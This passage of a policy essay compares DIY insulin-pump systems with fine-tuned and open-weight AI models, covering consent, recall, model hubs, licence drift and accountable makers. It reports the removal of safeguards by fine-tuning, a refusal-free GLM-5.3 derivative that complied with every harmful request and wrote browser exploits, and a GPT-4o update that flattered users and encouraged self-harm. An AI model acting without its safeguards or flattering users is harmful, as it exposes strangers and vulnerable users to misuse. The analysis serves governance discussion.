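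British doctors may have more freedom than the charities suggest. Roberts and colleagues read the guidance of the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, and found nothing that stops a doctor from discussing or recommending a DIY system to an adult who can make their own decisions. They think a doctor who expects the patient to benefit may have a professional obligation to mention it. Moore and Quigley, in *Can Clinicians Be Held Liable for Caring for OS AID Users?*, say there is no legal duty to raise the subject. These are lawyers' readings, and a cautious doctor might want the Council to confirm them.

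The division between patient and device works less well for settings. Diabetes Canada wants professionals to help adjust them, and Braune and colleagues want the same from professionals with the right experience. As the earlier worked example showed, a wrong sensitivity factor can cause dangerously low blood sugar without breaking any limit. A doctor who advises on this setting has some control over the dose and can't leave all the responsibility to the patient. A written disclaimer doesn't change this, and Breakthrough T1D UK says a patient's letter of indemnity wouldn't settle the matter either. Still, advice from someone who understands insulin probably helps the patient more than a clear division of responsibility does.

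### Private, commercial and published models

Nobody seems to have applied this test to fine-tuning in print, so the comparison is an inference. The test's result depends on who uses the model and what they do with it.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on their own notes and runs it only on their own computer. If it gives bad advice about a medicine, only they are likely to act on it. They chose the model, and they can check its advice before acting, whereas a pump delivers insulin while its user is asleep. This person has a strong claim to be left alone. But their consent may be poorly informed. Someone who builds their own artificial pancreas has to pass an exam and wait weeks before they can use all its features, while a hobbyist who follows a fine-tuning tutorial may never learn that the training made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

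A model kept private can still hurt people other than its owner. The owner can use it to write fraudulent emails or make a fake photograph of a neighbour, and the victim has agreed to nothing. A relative who asks it a medical question is more like a child using an artificial pancreas that a parent built. The owner's claim to be left alone covers private use of the model, but not everything they do with its output.

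A company that fine-tunes a model for its customers needs a different justification, because it earns the income while its customers bear much of the risk. Customers could consent if the company told them what it had changed and what its tests had found. But the company with the school tutor may not know that its training weakened the model's refusals, in which case it can't tell them. The tutor's users are also children. A parent who ticks a box for a school app has thought about it far less than one who builds an insulin system, and often the school makes the decision.

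Some of the people affected aren't customers. If an employer uses a fine-tuned model to rank job applicants, an applicant may have no practical way to refuse. The closest diabetes comparison is a company that sells a dosing app, and the autonomy argument for DIY systems was never meant to excuse a company from testing its product.

Consent is weakest when someone publishes a model with weakened safeguards. The people who download it usually know about the change and want the model for that reason. A novelist who uses it to write a convincing villain may hurt nobody. But if a fraudster downloads the same model, the victims don't know it exists, can't refuse the risk and get nothing in return. The publisher is hardly exposed. Some downloaders may also be in danger, such as a person in crisis who gets encouragement where the original model would have refused.

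Publishing isn't the problem by itself, since the AAPS volunteers also publish their code to strangers, and a bad release would mainly hurt people who had chosen to build and wear the system. Someone who shares a model for translating recipes is in a similar position, if the training hasn't damaged the model's other behavior.

Harm reduction carries over only in part to fine-tuning. A clinic can support a patient with a DIY system because both want the patient to stay well. A hub that offered free safety tests to ordinary modifiers would do much the same. But helping a fraudster run a model more reliably would increase the harm to victims.

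### What open-weight advocates reply

Advocates of open weights would object that this gives too much attention to the worst users. Most people who modify models seem to have ordinary purposes, and Gomes stresses how much they stand to lose from restrictions. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips needed for AI. People elsewhere can download a small model and adapt it on hardware they already have.

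Gomes also gives evidence for the earlier argument that restriction drives activity out of sight. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past export controls. The argument is close to the harm-reduction argument for DIY insulin systems, and people do get around bans. But these examples concern office rules and hardware. They don't show what happens when a developer keeps the weights of a new model to itself, because users can't switch to an equally capable open model if none exists.

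Keeping a model's weights closed doesn't by itself make the model safe. Gomes points out that the cheap attack on safeguards described earlier also worked through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. That is a good argument for supervising such services, but open and closed models still differ, because a developer can't supervise the fine-tuning of weights that are already public.

The most important reply concerns marginal risk, which is the harm people could do with a model minus the harm they could already do without it. A dangerous answer adds little risk if a search engine gives the same one. Another uncensored copy of an old model adds almost none if everyone who wants a copy already has one. Clinicians reason similarly when they compare the risks of a DIY system with those of the diabetes the patient already has.

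An adult who uses a DIY artificial pancreas accepts a new risk of software faults and gets steadier blood glucose in return. With a published model, the user may get the benefit while a stranger bears the added risk. Even a small increase in risk then needs a reason that the stranger could accept, such as a large benefit to many other people.

The marginal-risk argument works well for models that can do no more than those already available, which probably includes most hobbyists' derivatives. It fails for the first open model that could, for example, guide a novice through making a biological weapon, because nothing comparable was available before. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing models for this reason.

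The baseline for comparison also changes. Suppose each new model release raised the chance of a serious attack by 5% from its level just before that release. Each increase would look minor, but after 15 releases the chance would have doubled. Comparing every release with a fixed earlier date would show the total increase, but it would also count risks created by others against the newest developer. In diabetes, by contrast, the baseline has improved. Patients have less to gain from building their own systems as approved ones get better and more people can get them.

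A person who fine-tunes a model for private use and bears the consequences resembles a patient who builds their own artificial pancreas. Someone who sets up a model for a relative resembles a parent who builds a system for a child. A company that fine-tunes models for customers is closer to a device manufacturer. A person who publishes a capable model without its safeguards has no real counterpart among self-builders. The closest comparison would be someone who posted a program for changing the dose on a stranger's pump.

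## What can be recalled: pumps, software and model weights

DIY dosing software is as easy to copy as a model's weights. Everyone who builds AAPS in a browser first makes a private copy of the code on GitHub, so deleting the public version would leave those copies in place. But the software needs a pump, a sensor and insulin to work, and each setup doses only one person. Companies make all three, and users have to keep replacing them, which gives manufacturers and regulators some control over a system they never approved. A copied model needs only a computer, and one copy can serve many people.

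### The pump recall of 2019

On 27 June 2019, the FDA announced that Medtronic was recalling the MiniMed 508 and some Paradigm pumps because of a security weakness. According to the FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019), someone nearby could connect to one of these pumps wirelessly and change its settings, making it give too much insulin or stop giving any. The agency knew of no patients harmed this way. Mulero (2019), in *FDA Warns of Cyber Risk With Medtronic Insulin Pumps*, reports that the US Department of Homeland Security also issued an advisory.

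Self-builders had sought out old Medtronic pumps because some of them accept commands from outside software, a feature close to the weakness that worried the FDA. The FDA told patients awaiting a replacement to connect their pump only to other Medtronic devices and software, so following that advice meant switching off a DIY system. HealthDay's *Medtronic recalls some insulin pumps as FDA warns they could be hacked* (2019) reports that one expert, Zonszein, worried that DIY systems could also be at risk because people share the building instructions online. The instructions seem a minor part of the problem, since an attacker could exploit the pump whether or not its owner had built anything.

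Medtronic couldn't fix these pumps with an update, so it offered other pump models instead. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2019) gives an estimate of 4,000 US patients using the recalled pumps. It is unclear whether that figure includes people who bought theirs second-hand.

A self-builder with a working system had to decide whether to exchange the pump. A more secure replacement would protect them from an attack that nobody was known to have suffered, but it would probably also reject commands from their own dosing program. The FDA could only recommend the exchange, and Medtronic had no way to switch off a pump whose owner wanted to keep it.

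| Lever | Who held it | Effect on the old pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | Medtronic | None, because these models couldn't take one |
| Replacement | Medtronic | Removed the pumps of patients who accepted |
| Public warning | FDA and Homeland Security | Informed owners but obliged nobody to act |
| More secure new models | Medtronic | Stopped new sales from adding to the problem |
| Insulin and pump supplies | Pharmacies, doctors and suppliers | No sign that anyone withheld them |

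Withholding supplies would have been the most effective way to stop people using the pumps, and by far the most dangerous. A pump without insulin or fresh tubing is useless within days, which leaves the patient without working treatment, as the Alberta patient learned when a pharmacist refused a prescription.

The recall still helped shrink the supply of affected pumps, since Medtronic was taking some back, the others were ageing, and no more were being made. Nobody seems to have published figures on how quickly the supply fell. Manufacturers could also limit DIY use by designing new models to shut out the software.

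### What happens to a copy of a model

A partial recall of pumps achieves part of its purpose, but a partial recall of model weights achieves almost nothing. If owners returned 3,000 of the 4,000 pumps, the other 1,000 would still put their owners at risk, but their number would fall every year. If 3,000 of 4,000 people who had downloaded a dangerous model deleted it, the other 1,000 could replace all the deleted copies in an afternoon.

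Even very large models are quick to copy. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, according to *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). At one byte per weight, the file is about 753 gigabytes and takes about 100 minutes to download over a gigabit connection, while small models take seconds or minutes.

| | Insulin pump | Dosing software | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
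| Cost of another copy | The price of a manufactured device | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| People one copy can serve | One | One, through that person's pump | As many as the computer can handle |
| Recall | The maker can offer an exchange | Private copies remain | Private copies remain |
| Updates | Impossible for the recalled Medtronic pumps | Volunteers publish them, each user installs them | The developer may publish a new model, each user decides whether to switch |
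| Traceability | Serial number and sales records, until someone resells it | The user's phone and log | Often weak after someone renames or modifies the file |

The number of people one copy can serve makes the largest difference. A pump treats one person at a time. A computer running a model can serve 8,640 different people a day, even if it takes ten seconds over each answer and handles only one request at a time. Commercial servers handle many requests at once.

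In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which it could do because everyone used the model on its servers. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's larger open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could have stopped offering the file, but it could not have stopped people from using or sharing copies they already had.

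Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional", because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. They add that a flaw in a popular model can spread to every application built on it, and that a fix helps only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. Self-builders also decide for themselves whether to install an update, but the risk of skipping one is mostly to their own health, whereas a company that doesn't adopt a model fix may endanger its customers.

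Modified models are also harder to repair than modified software. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) explain that a programmer who finds a bug in open-source software can propose a correction, which the project can inspect and merge into the version everyone uses. AAPS's volunteers work this way. With open weights, an outsider usually lacks the training data and can't predict exactly what a change will do, so there is no comparable way to merge thousands of people's corrections.

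Nobel and colleagues' argument that outsiders with only the weights are limited to tinkering, and couldn't have turned Meta's Llama 2 into something like Llama 3, now seems too confident. 凤凰网科技's *智谱GLM-5.3上线* (2026) reports Z.AI's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that most of the improvement came from further training. Z.AI has its own data and large computers, which most outsiders don't, but its result shows that someone with enough resources can add a lot to an existing set of weights.

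The fingerprints mentioned earlier can sometimes link a derivative to its original, but they don't show who made the changes or who has copies. A pump's serial number at least leads to its first buyer.

### One skilled modifier can supply many users

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups by skill and resources. Ordinary users run whatever models they can find without changing the weights. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can modify a model thoroughly and build other software around it. The best-equipped actors have resources close to those of the original developer.

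Estimates of the danger should consider professional teams and ordinary users together, because once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and published the result, an ordinary user can download it without knowing how the team did it. If a safeguard takes an expert a month to remove, it delays the first unsafe copy by a month, but once that copy is published, making another takes only as long as a download.

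DIY insulin systems also rely on a few skilled people. Most self-builders couldn't have written the dosing program, and Boost's developer gave users an aggressive variant that few of them could have designed. But each user still has to obtain their own pump and sensor, build the app and complete the setup stages. Someone who downloads a model that doesn't refuse requests has no equivalent steps to complete.

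In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models under one label for models that don't refuse requests, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Many of these may be copies or compressed versions of one another, so the count is better evidence of how easily people can find such a model than of how many people know how to make one.

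### GLM-5.3 in August 2026

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 more carefully than developers of open-weight models usually release theirs. It opened access in stages and released the weights last. An AI governance researcher at Concordia AI told reporters that, as far as the researcher knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with Z.AI, so it isn't a detached observer, but the delay itself is documented.

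| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.AI announces GLM-5.3, with access for subscribers to its coding service |
| 19 August | Z.AI opens the model to other companies' software and promises the weights for the following Friday |
| 28 August | Z.AI publishes the weights |
| 31 August | A US start-up launches a commercial version without the refusals |
| Early October | Hugging Face removes one derivative marketed for cyberattacks |

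IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.AI added two weeks of safety evaluation because of GLM-5.3's cybersecurity abilities. The commercial version without refusals appeared three days after the weights. 商傳媒 (2026), a Taiwanese news outlet, says this version launched on the Monday of that week and that the start-up behind it claims to have kept the original's reasoning and programming abilities.

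By then, open-weight models were very close to the best closed ones. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and work as an agent. According to IT之家, that score matches the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and ties Kimi K3 for the best open-weight result. Closed developers have since released newer models, and a tie on one index doesn't mean equal ability at everything. Open-weight models are therefore better described as a few months behind, which fits the low end of the 3 to 12 month lag in the Singapore Consensus.

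Because the lag is short, an unfiltered derivative can have abilities that first appeared only recently. In September, Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known web browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports both findings in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI news site Transformer.

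Z.AI had described several layers of protection, including screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training stays with the weights when someone runs them elsewhere, and a person determined to modify the model can quickly remove most trained safeguards.

The two weeks before public release gave Z.AI a last chance to find a problem serious enough to cancel it, and gave its security partners early access to the model. Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, and defenders could use a head start to repair such flaws. But like a pump trial before sale, a staged release can lead the maker to withhold the product without giving it any control over the product after release.

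Z.AI's licence did little to prevent the commercial version. It permits fine-tuning and commercial use. Only organisations with annual turnover above $10 billion need a safety review to offer GLM-5.3 as a service, so a small company could sell access without one. The threshold seems aimed at the largest cloud providers, though a start-up that removes the model's refusals probably poses a greater risk of misuse than a large provider that keeps them.

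### Hardware still limits the largest models

Running GLM-5.3 is much harder than copying it. At one byte per weight, the model needs at least ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressing it to half a byte per weight would reduce this to five, not counting the memory needed for users' requests. People can run large models on cheaper machines if they accept slow answers, but few hobbyists can run this one well at home.

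Tse and colleagues therefore think that misuse of the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. This is true of people who run the model themselves, but the start-up's commercial version shows that others can pay a company for both the modification and the computing.

Such a company is also much easier to find than thousands of anonymous downloaders because it has a name, customers and probably a cloud provider. It can also refuse requests. According to 商傳媒, this start-up's models still don't produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. A regulator could order a company like this to add other limits, check its customers or close the service. In this respect a hosted model resembles the hosted dosing service discussed earlier.

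No US federal rule required any of this in September 2026. 商傳媒 reports that the government had no policy requiring developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and that its new voluntary pre-release safety checks excluded open models. Tech Policy Press attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign defending the value of open models, run by the chipmaker Nvidia and a group called the Little Tech Association. They have a point, since open weights let small firms adapt a model without depending on its developer. But this is a weaker argument for exempting a company that sells access to a model it has stripped of safeguards, because that company could accept a review while the weights stayed open.

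Cloud providers are a less certain point of control. A provider that offers a model as a service knows which model it is and can look for abuse. A provider that rents out bare machines may know only how many chips a customer rents and for how long. To learn more, it would have to inspect its customers' work, which hospitals and law firms would have good reason to resist.

Gomes defends the chip controls described earlier by arguing that weights are more like encryption software than centrifuges. Anyone can distribute a file instantly, but chips come from factories. Gomes would require several countries to agree before anyone activated a restriction, and would also require public logs, independent audits and an expiry date, so that a government couldn't quietly use the controls for censorship.

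Even when someone runs a large model, such controls would have trouble distinguishing a safe copy from an unsafe one. GLM-5.3 and a version of it without refusals can have the same number of weights and do the same kind of arithmetic, so a chip that permits one would normally permit the other. Gomes separately proposes that commercial distributors of open-weight models bear a proportionate share of liability for foreseeable harm. That proposal fits this case more closely, and it requires a company that a court can reach but no special hardware.

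Hardware limits also weaken as models become more efficient, because a given level of AI ability runs on smaller and smaller computers. A pump, by contrast, will always need insulin to harm anyone. IT之家 repeats Z.AI's claim that GLM-5.3 reached its score with fewer weights and a lower cost per request than comparable models.

### What Hugging Face removes

For downloadable models, the closest equivalent to a shop that can take a product off its shelves is the model hub. In July 2026, Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face with tags marking them as unfiltered, and found that many were still there in November. 10a Labs' count, given earlier, is nearly twice as high, probably because 10a Labs searched more broadly.

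Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily break that rule, because the modified model can also help a company test its own network. Whether a model breaks the rule depends on what someone designed it for, and the easiest evidence of that is the uploader's description.

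In early October, Hugging Face took down a derivative of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader's other unfiltered models stayed on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3, as did similarly advertised models from other people. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed only one. If the reason was how the model was described, an uploader could comply by changing the name without changing the weights.

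Hubs have struggled with image models too. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, describes a European watchdog's test of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face. Seven would produce a fake nude image of a woman when plainly asked, and the watchdog found that only 3% of tools had any moderation. A strict rule is easier to justify here than for text models, because a hub can test for this one output and the person in the picture hasn't consented. A text model without refusals may have thousands of uses, and a reviewer can't test them all.

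Removing a model can reduce harm even though copies survive. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but said this was different from offering the result to everyone. A person who has to search obscure sites for a model may give up or download something that doesn't work. Nobody seems to have measured how many people removal deters.

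The developer of one tool for removing refusals replied that the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine". That describes the software fairly, and a hub that banned all unfiltered models would inconvenience novelists and security researchers. But instead of banning them, Hugging Face could put such models behind a request form, as some uploaders already do by making users accept conditions first, and vet people who request the most capable models.

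Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which Stokel-Walker also reports, complicates the question of who should decide. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, so it has a commercial reason to keep Hugging Face permissive, and it has campaigned against reviewing those models before release. But it also has more money for moderation than a small company would.

### Licence terms get lost in re-uploads

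Developers often attach conditions to their weights, such as a ban on weapons work or surveillance. Nobel and colleagues point out that such bans conflict with the standard definition of open-source software, which doesn't allow a licence to restrict what the software is used for. Llama 3.2's list of prohibited uses was one reason it didn't qualify as open source.

The conditions also tend to disappear as people modify the model. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined 2.14 million repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. They found 1,916 original models with restrictions on harmful uses and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten generations of changes.

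Public evidence of the restrictions halved about every 1.31 generations. At that rate, about 7% would be left after five generations, the depth of the IBM family tree mentioned earlier. Public information was enough to determine a model's restrictions in 38% of cases after one generation and 9% after seven, though the share rose above half at some points in between.

The usual cause is that the modifier doesn't restate the licence terms. Fine-tuning copies a model's abilities into the derivative automatically, but not these terms. Merging models with different terms adds another problem. Among merged models with at least one restricted parent, 6.6% had a permissive licence when the parents' terms conflicted, compared with 4.5% when all the parents were restricted. The difference is small, and Xu and colleagues caution that the models' age may explain some of it.

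Labels that do survive may be wrong. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) examined 232,270 chains that run from training data through a model to an application. In 91,067 (39%), an unknown licence near the start had become a definite one further along. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in the standard field, so a careful company often has nothing to check the label against.

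Ordinary software retains licence restrictions better. Xu and colleagues compared the models with packages on PyPI, the main library of Python software. They scored each package's licence by how restrictive it was, starting from packages with the strictest open-source terms, which scored 1. The average fell to 0.53 after one step along the chain of dependencies and 0.42 after two, then mostly levelled off instead of continuing towards zero. Software packages list the packages they depend on in a machine-readable form, so anyone can follow the chain back to the original licence.

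Hubs could partly fix this. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule under which a model with no stated licence inherits its parents' terms. The rule did not change how many generations remained checkable until the hub enforced it for more than half of the unlabelled models, because many of those models have no ancestor with a known licence. A stricter rule worked better. It required every model to have a declared licence and treated a model as restricted if nobody could establish its terms. With 75% enforcement, the number of checkable generations rose from seven to about 20 on average.

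The stricter rule would sometimes impose restrictions that no developer chose, which could discourage people from using harmless models. Legal obligations also apply even when a label is missing, and fraudsters can ignore a label they see. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes better documents and licence terms for developers and hubs, but acknowledges that these also need enforcement and technical means of detecting misuse. A reliable label is most likely to help companies that want to comply but currently can't find out what they agreed to. Hugging Face could ask for the declaration whenever someone uploads a model, but it couldn't control copies shared elsewhere.

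## How a self-built system gains an accountable maker

A clear licence label helps a company use a model lawfully, but somebody still has to investigate and correct the model's faults. Tidepool, a Californian non-profit, took on that work for Loop, a DIY insulin system. It adopted Loop's code, accepted a manufacturer's duties and won FDA clearance for its own version in January 2023. It could do this partly because the FDA had begun to assess sensors, pumps and dosing programs separately.

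### Separate rules for the sensor, the pump and the program

Before 2018, the FDA treated an insulin pump either as a stand-alone device or as part of one fixed system in its highest-risk class. Between March 2018 and December 2019, it created a category for each part of such a system, so that a cleared sensor from one company could work with a cleared pump from another.

| Part | FDA category | First product | What the maker must show |
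|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Integrated continuous glucose monitor (March 2018) | Dexcom G6 | Accuracy against laboratory blood tests, no long gaps in the data, secure transmission |
| Pump | Alternate controller enabled pump (February 2019) | Tandem t:slim X2 | Accurate dosing, secure communication, safe behaviour when the connection fails |
| Dosing program | Interoperable automated glycemic controller (December 2019) | Tandem Control-IQ | Clinical results, safe use by patients, limits on which devices can connect, event logs, a plan for handling incidents |

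The sensor rules are the most exact. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) requires a maker to show with 95% confidence that more than 87% of all readings fall within 20% of the blood value, and that more than 99% of readings above 180 mg/dL fall within 40%. The sensor in the earlier worked example read 280 when true glucose was 180, an error of 56%. Fewer than one in a hundred high readings may be that far off, although a sensor that barely passed could still produce two or three a day in someone whose glucose stayed high. The maker's study also can't contain any reading above 180 when the blood value is below 70, an error that would lead a dosing program to add insulin when glucose is already low.

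The FDA's rules for dosing programs address several problems that DIY users have had. Under its *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), a program may normally connect only to sensors and pumps that the agency has cleared in the matching categories. This would have ruled out the add-on reader involved in the 2019 overdose. The program must also log its commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, because the FDA counts failure to find the cause of a malfunction as a separate risk. The program's maker and the makers of the pump and sensor must agree on who will handle and investigate complaints and report injuries. If the FDA thinks it necessary, the program's maker must also keep collecting data after launch to look for rare accidents, which no study of DIY systems has been large enough to find.

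It is hard to tell how much of this the DIY movement caused. When the FDA authorised the pump, its commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, said patients had told the agency that they wanted to customise their own devices, but he didn't mention self-built systems. In an undergraduate thesis, *From DIY to FDA*, Giron (2026) argues that organised patients put pressure on manufacturers and prompted the FDA to turn to modular standards. But the charity JDRF had also started an Open Protocol Initiative in 2017 to give users more control over their devices, according to its *Tidepool to Develop Tidepool Loop with New $6M Funding Commitment*. Dexcom and Tandem, which stood to gain from a quicker review of later products, made the requests that led to the sensor and program categories. The movement was probably one cause among several, and nobody seems to have shown that the FDA would have acted differently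 without it.

### From Loop to Tidepool Loop

Nate Racklyeft and Pete Schwamb wrote the first version of Loop, according to a journal abstract on Stanford Health Care's website. Tidepool already ran a service where patients uploaded data from their devices. Its founder, Howard Look, has a daughter with type 1 diabetes who used Loop. MedTech Dive reports that in 2018 Tidepool hired some of the people who had worked on Loop, and that JDRF and the Helmsley Charitable Trust together contributed $6 million.

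Look told T1D Exchange that Tidepool brought the DIY code into its existing quality management system, the written procedures a manufacturer uses to control design, changes and complaints. From then on, Tidepool had to do the work that volunteers and self-builders had shared, or make sure someone else did.

Tidepool also made the program more restrictive. The FDA's clearance letter and Tidepool's summary, in a copy hosted by the consultancy Innolitics, list the limits. Users can set a target range between 87 and 180 mg/dL and a safety limit between 67 and 110 mg/dL, below which the app stops insulin. The app adjusts the basal rate automatically, but the user has to confirm any correction bolus it recommends. A doctor or nurse chooses the first settings, and users must complete training in the app before they start.

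For the application, Tidepool analysed the hazards, had 51 ordinary people try the app in simulated conditions, and had outsiders try to break into it. It ran more than 2,900 automated tests on every build. It also wrote simulators that could imitate a pump or a sensor, including one with an empty reservoir or a failing battery, so it could test the dosing program without relying on a particular device.

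The clinical evidence came from self-builders. Tidepool used the Loop study described earlier, this time including people who already used the program, for a total of 872 participants. The FDA needed to know how the cleared version would perform, so Tidepool selected participants who were at least six years old, used one of two insulins and had kept their settings within the new limits at least 90% of the time. Only 175 people, or 20%, qualified.

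These 175 users increased their time in range from 62% to 70%. They had 42.3 severe lows per 100 person-years, down from 192 in the three months before they joined. But 42.3 is nearly twice the rate of 22.6 among all new users over a year, which is surprising for people who stayed within stricter limits. The rate of 42.3 is based on just 23 events in about 54 person-years, and 13 of those happened to the 26 people who had had a severe low shortly before joining. The reviewers attributed one event to Loop. According to the summary, the rate was high partly because users were questioned weekly and because the study admitted people whom other trials would have excluded. Both explanations are reasonable, but the group is too small to show that the limits prevent severe lows.

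By comparison, Control-IQ had been tested in two randomised trials with 269 participants in all. The FDA accepted weaker clinical evidence from Tidepool, together with the laboratory tests and the program's similarity to Control-IQ. If the self-builders had not been willing to share their data, Tidepool would probably have had to pay for a trial.

Marketing has since claimed more than the study can support. The *Loop Algorithm* page for twiist, a pump described below, advertises a 90% reduction in severe lows among new users. That figure seems to be based on the comparison with remembered events discussed earlier.

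### A cleared program without a pump

The FDA took 767 days to clear Tidepool Loop, but nobody could use it at that point. Medtronic and Insulet had helped with development, but Medtronic stopped work on a compatible pump and Insulet concentrated on its own system. The interoperable pumps then on sale worked only with dosing programs from the same manufacturer. The new categories had made it lawful to combine devices from different manufacturers, but they did not require any company to offer this.

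The code reached patients through a different product, Sequel Med Tech's twiist pump, which uses an adapted version. Tidepool announced in March 2024 that the FDA had given the pump its own clearance. Sales began in July 2025, seven years after Tidepool took up the project. Diabettech's *A “twiist” of Fate* (2026) cites an estimate of 2,000 to 5,000 users by December 2025 and calls such numbers speculative. In October 2025, Tidepool (2025) still described its own app as unavailable, and a June 2026 company release carried by TMCnet (2026) mentions only partners' adaptations.

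The modular rules have begun to work as intended on this pump. The pump first worked with one sensor, and Sequel added another in 2026, according to diaTribe's *twiist*. Diabeloop (2026), a French company, plans to offer its own dosing program on twiist in the US in 2027, which would give users a choice of two. In October 2026 the FDA also cleared twiist for adults with type 2 diabetes who use insulin. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that 307 such adults raised their time in range from 57% to 73% in a 13-week trial, with no severe lows.

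According to a description cited by James and colleagues, Tidepool Loop stayed largely open-source, though the parts that communicate with partners' devices are probably hidden. A user can therefore study how the program calculates a dose but can't easily put a changed version on the pump. Tidepool also publishes its quality management system, which an outside body certified in April 2025 to ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers.

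Open code also limits what Tidepool is responsible for. Christopher Snider of Tidepool told T1D Exchange that twiist and Tidepool Loop might develop in different directions, and that Tidepool wouldn't necessarily have a say in later versions of twiist. Sequel is responsible for those versions. Volunteers still maintain the original Loop, which has no manufacturer. Clearance applied to particular versions controlled by particular companies, and didn't carry over to anyone who copied the code.

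### Why the EU is harder

According to James and colleagues, Class III rules in the EU require a dosing program to have full technical documentation, clinical evidence for the specific device, and equivalence contracts. Decentralised open-source groups generally have neither the money nor the legal structure to meet these requirements.

In the EU, a company that wants to rely on another firm's Class III device needs a contract giving it continuing access to that firm's technical documents. This is a particular obstacle because few manufacturers would sign such a contract with a rival that intends to publish its code. In the US, Tidepool did not need a competitor's consent to argue that its program was substantially equivalent to that competitor's product, Control-IQ.

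An established company can still get approval. Diabeloop obtained it in the EU for its newer program, DBLG2, under the current Regulation in August 2025, according to Diabettech. It already had more than 12,000 users in Europe and a business that could pay for the work. Tidepool, which had revenue of about $8 million in the year to June 2021, needed outside funding and two years of review to get a Class II device cleared in the US.

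### Why people still build their own

When the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, Look told MedTech Dive that "there will always be a vibrant, thriving DIY community". The study helps to explain why, since four in five participants fell outside the group for whom Tidepool sought clearance. Some were too young or used another insulin, but others chose settings that the cleared app doesn't allow.

Meals are another reason. In January 2026, Lal and colleagues still found no approved system cleared to work without meal entries. Diabettech points out that DBLG2 keeps managing glucose if a user doesn't declare a meal, but that doesn't mean it is approved for use without declaring meals. Medtronic's successor to the 780G, MiniMed Vivera, may narrow the gap. In a first trial, 24 adults spent 82.3% of the time in range when they announced every meal and 73.8% when they announced none. Each phase lasted only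 three weeks, and the participants already had well-controlled diabetes, so Bellini rightly treats the results as preliminary.

Price and poor access also matter, and some people trust the volunteers more. Anna McCollister, a consultant with type 1 diabetes, told MedTech Dive that nearly everyone she knew in the Loop project was a patient or a patient's parent or spouse, and so had a personal interest in fixing bugs quickly.

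An approved version therefore gave people another choice without replacing the self-built one. It came late, but it was a real improvement for patients who wanted a prescription, a helpline and someone to complain to.

### What an accountable derivative would need

No comparable route seems to exist for derivative models. The table shows what such a route might include, and its last column is inferred from the diabetes case.

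| Requirement | Tidepool Loop | Derivative model |
|---|---|---|
| A named party | Tidepool, which applied for clearance | A company, university or non-profit that a court can reach |
| Version control | Written change procedures and a list of every software component | A hash (a short code computed from the file) for each release, with a record of its parent model and training data |
| Tests after each change | Automated tests on every build | The same harmful and everyday requests, before and after each round of fine-tuning |
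| Incident reports | A plan that divides complaints and investigations among the makers | A contact for users, saved requests where privacy allows, and an agreement with the original developer |
| A stated range of changes | Procedures for adding new pumps and sensors | Kinds of fine-tuning that the original developer has tried, with the results |

Version control should be easier for models than for insulin systems. Changing one number in a model file changes the file's hash, so a hospital could check in seconds whether it is running the tested version. A hub could also use the fingerprints mentioned earlier to check the modifier's declared parent model.

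Testing a language model is harder than testing Tidepool's software. Tidepool's programmers know what dose the software should calculate in each test, so they can mark the result right or wrong, whereas a test of a language model only samples what it might do. If a derivative gives no seriously harmful answer to 330 harmful requests, the number Qi and colleagues used in 2023, its true failure rate on requests like these could still be as high as 0.9%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that upper limit below 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without a failure. A modifier could run that many overnight at modest cost, given the questions and a reliable way to mark the answers.

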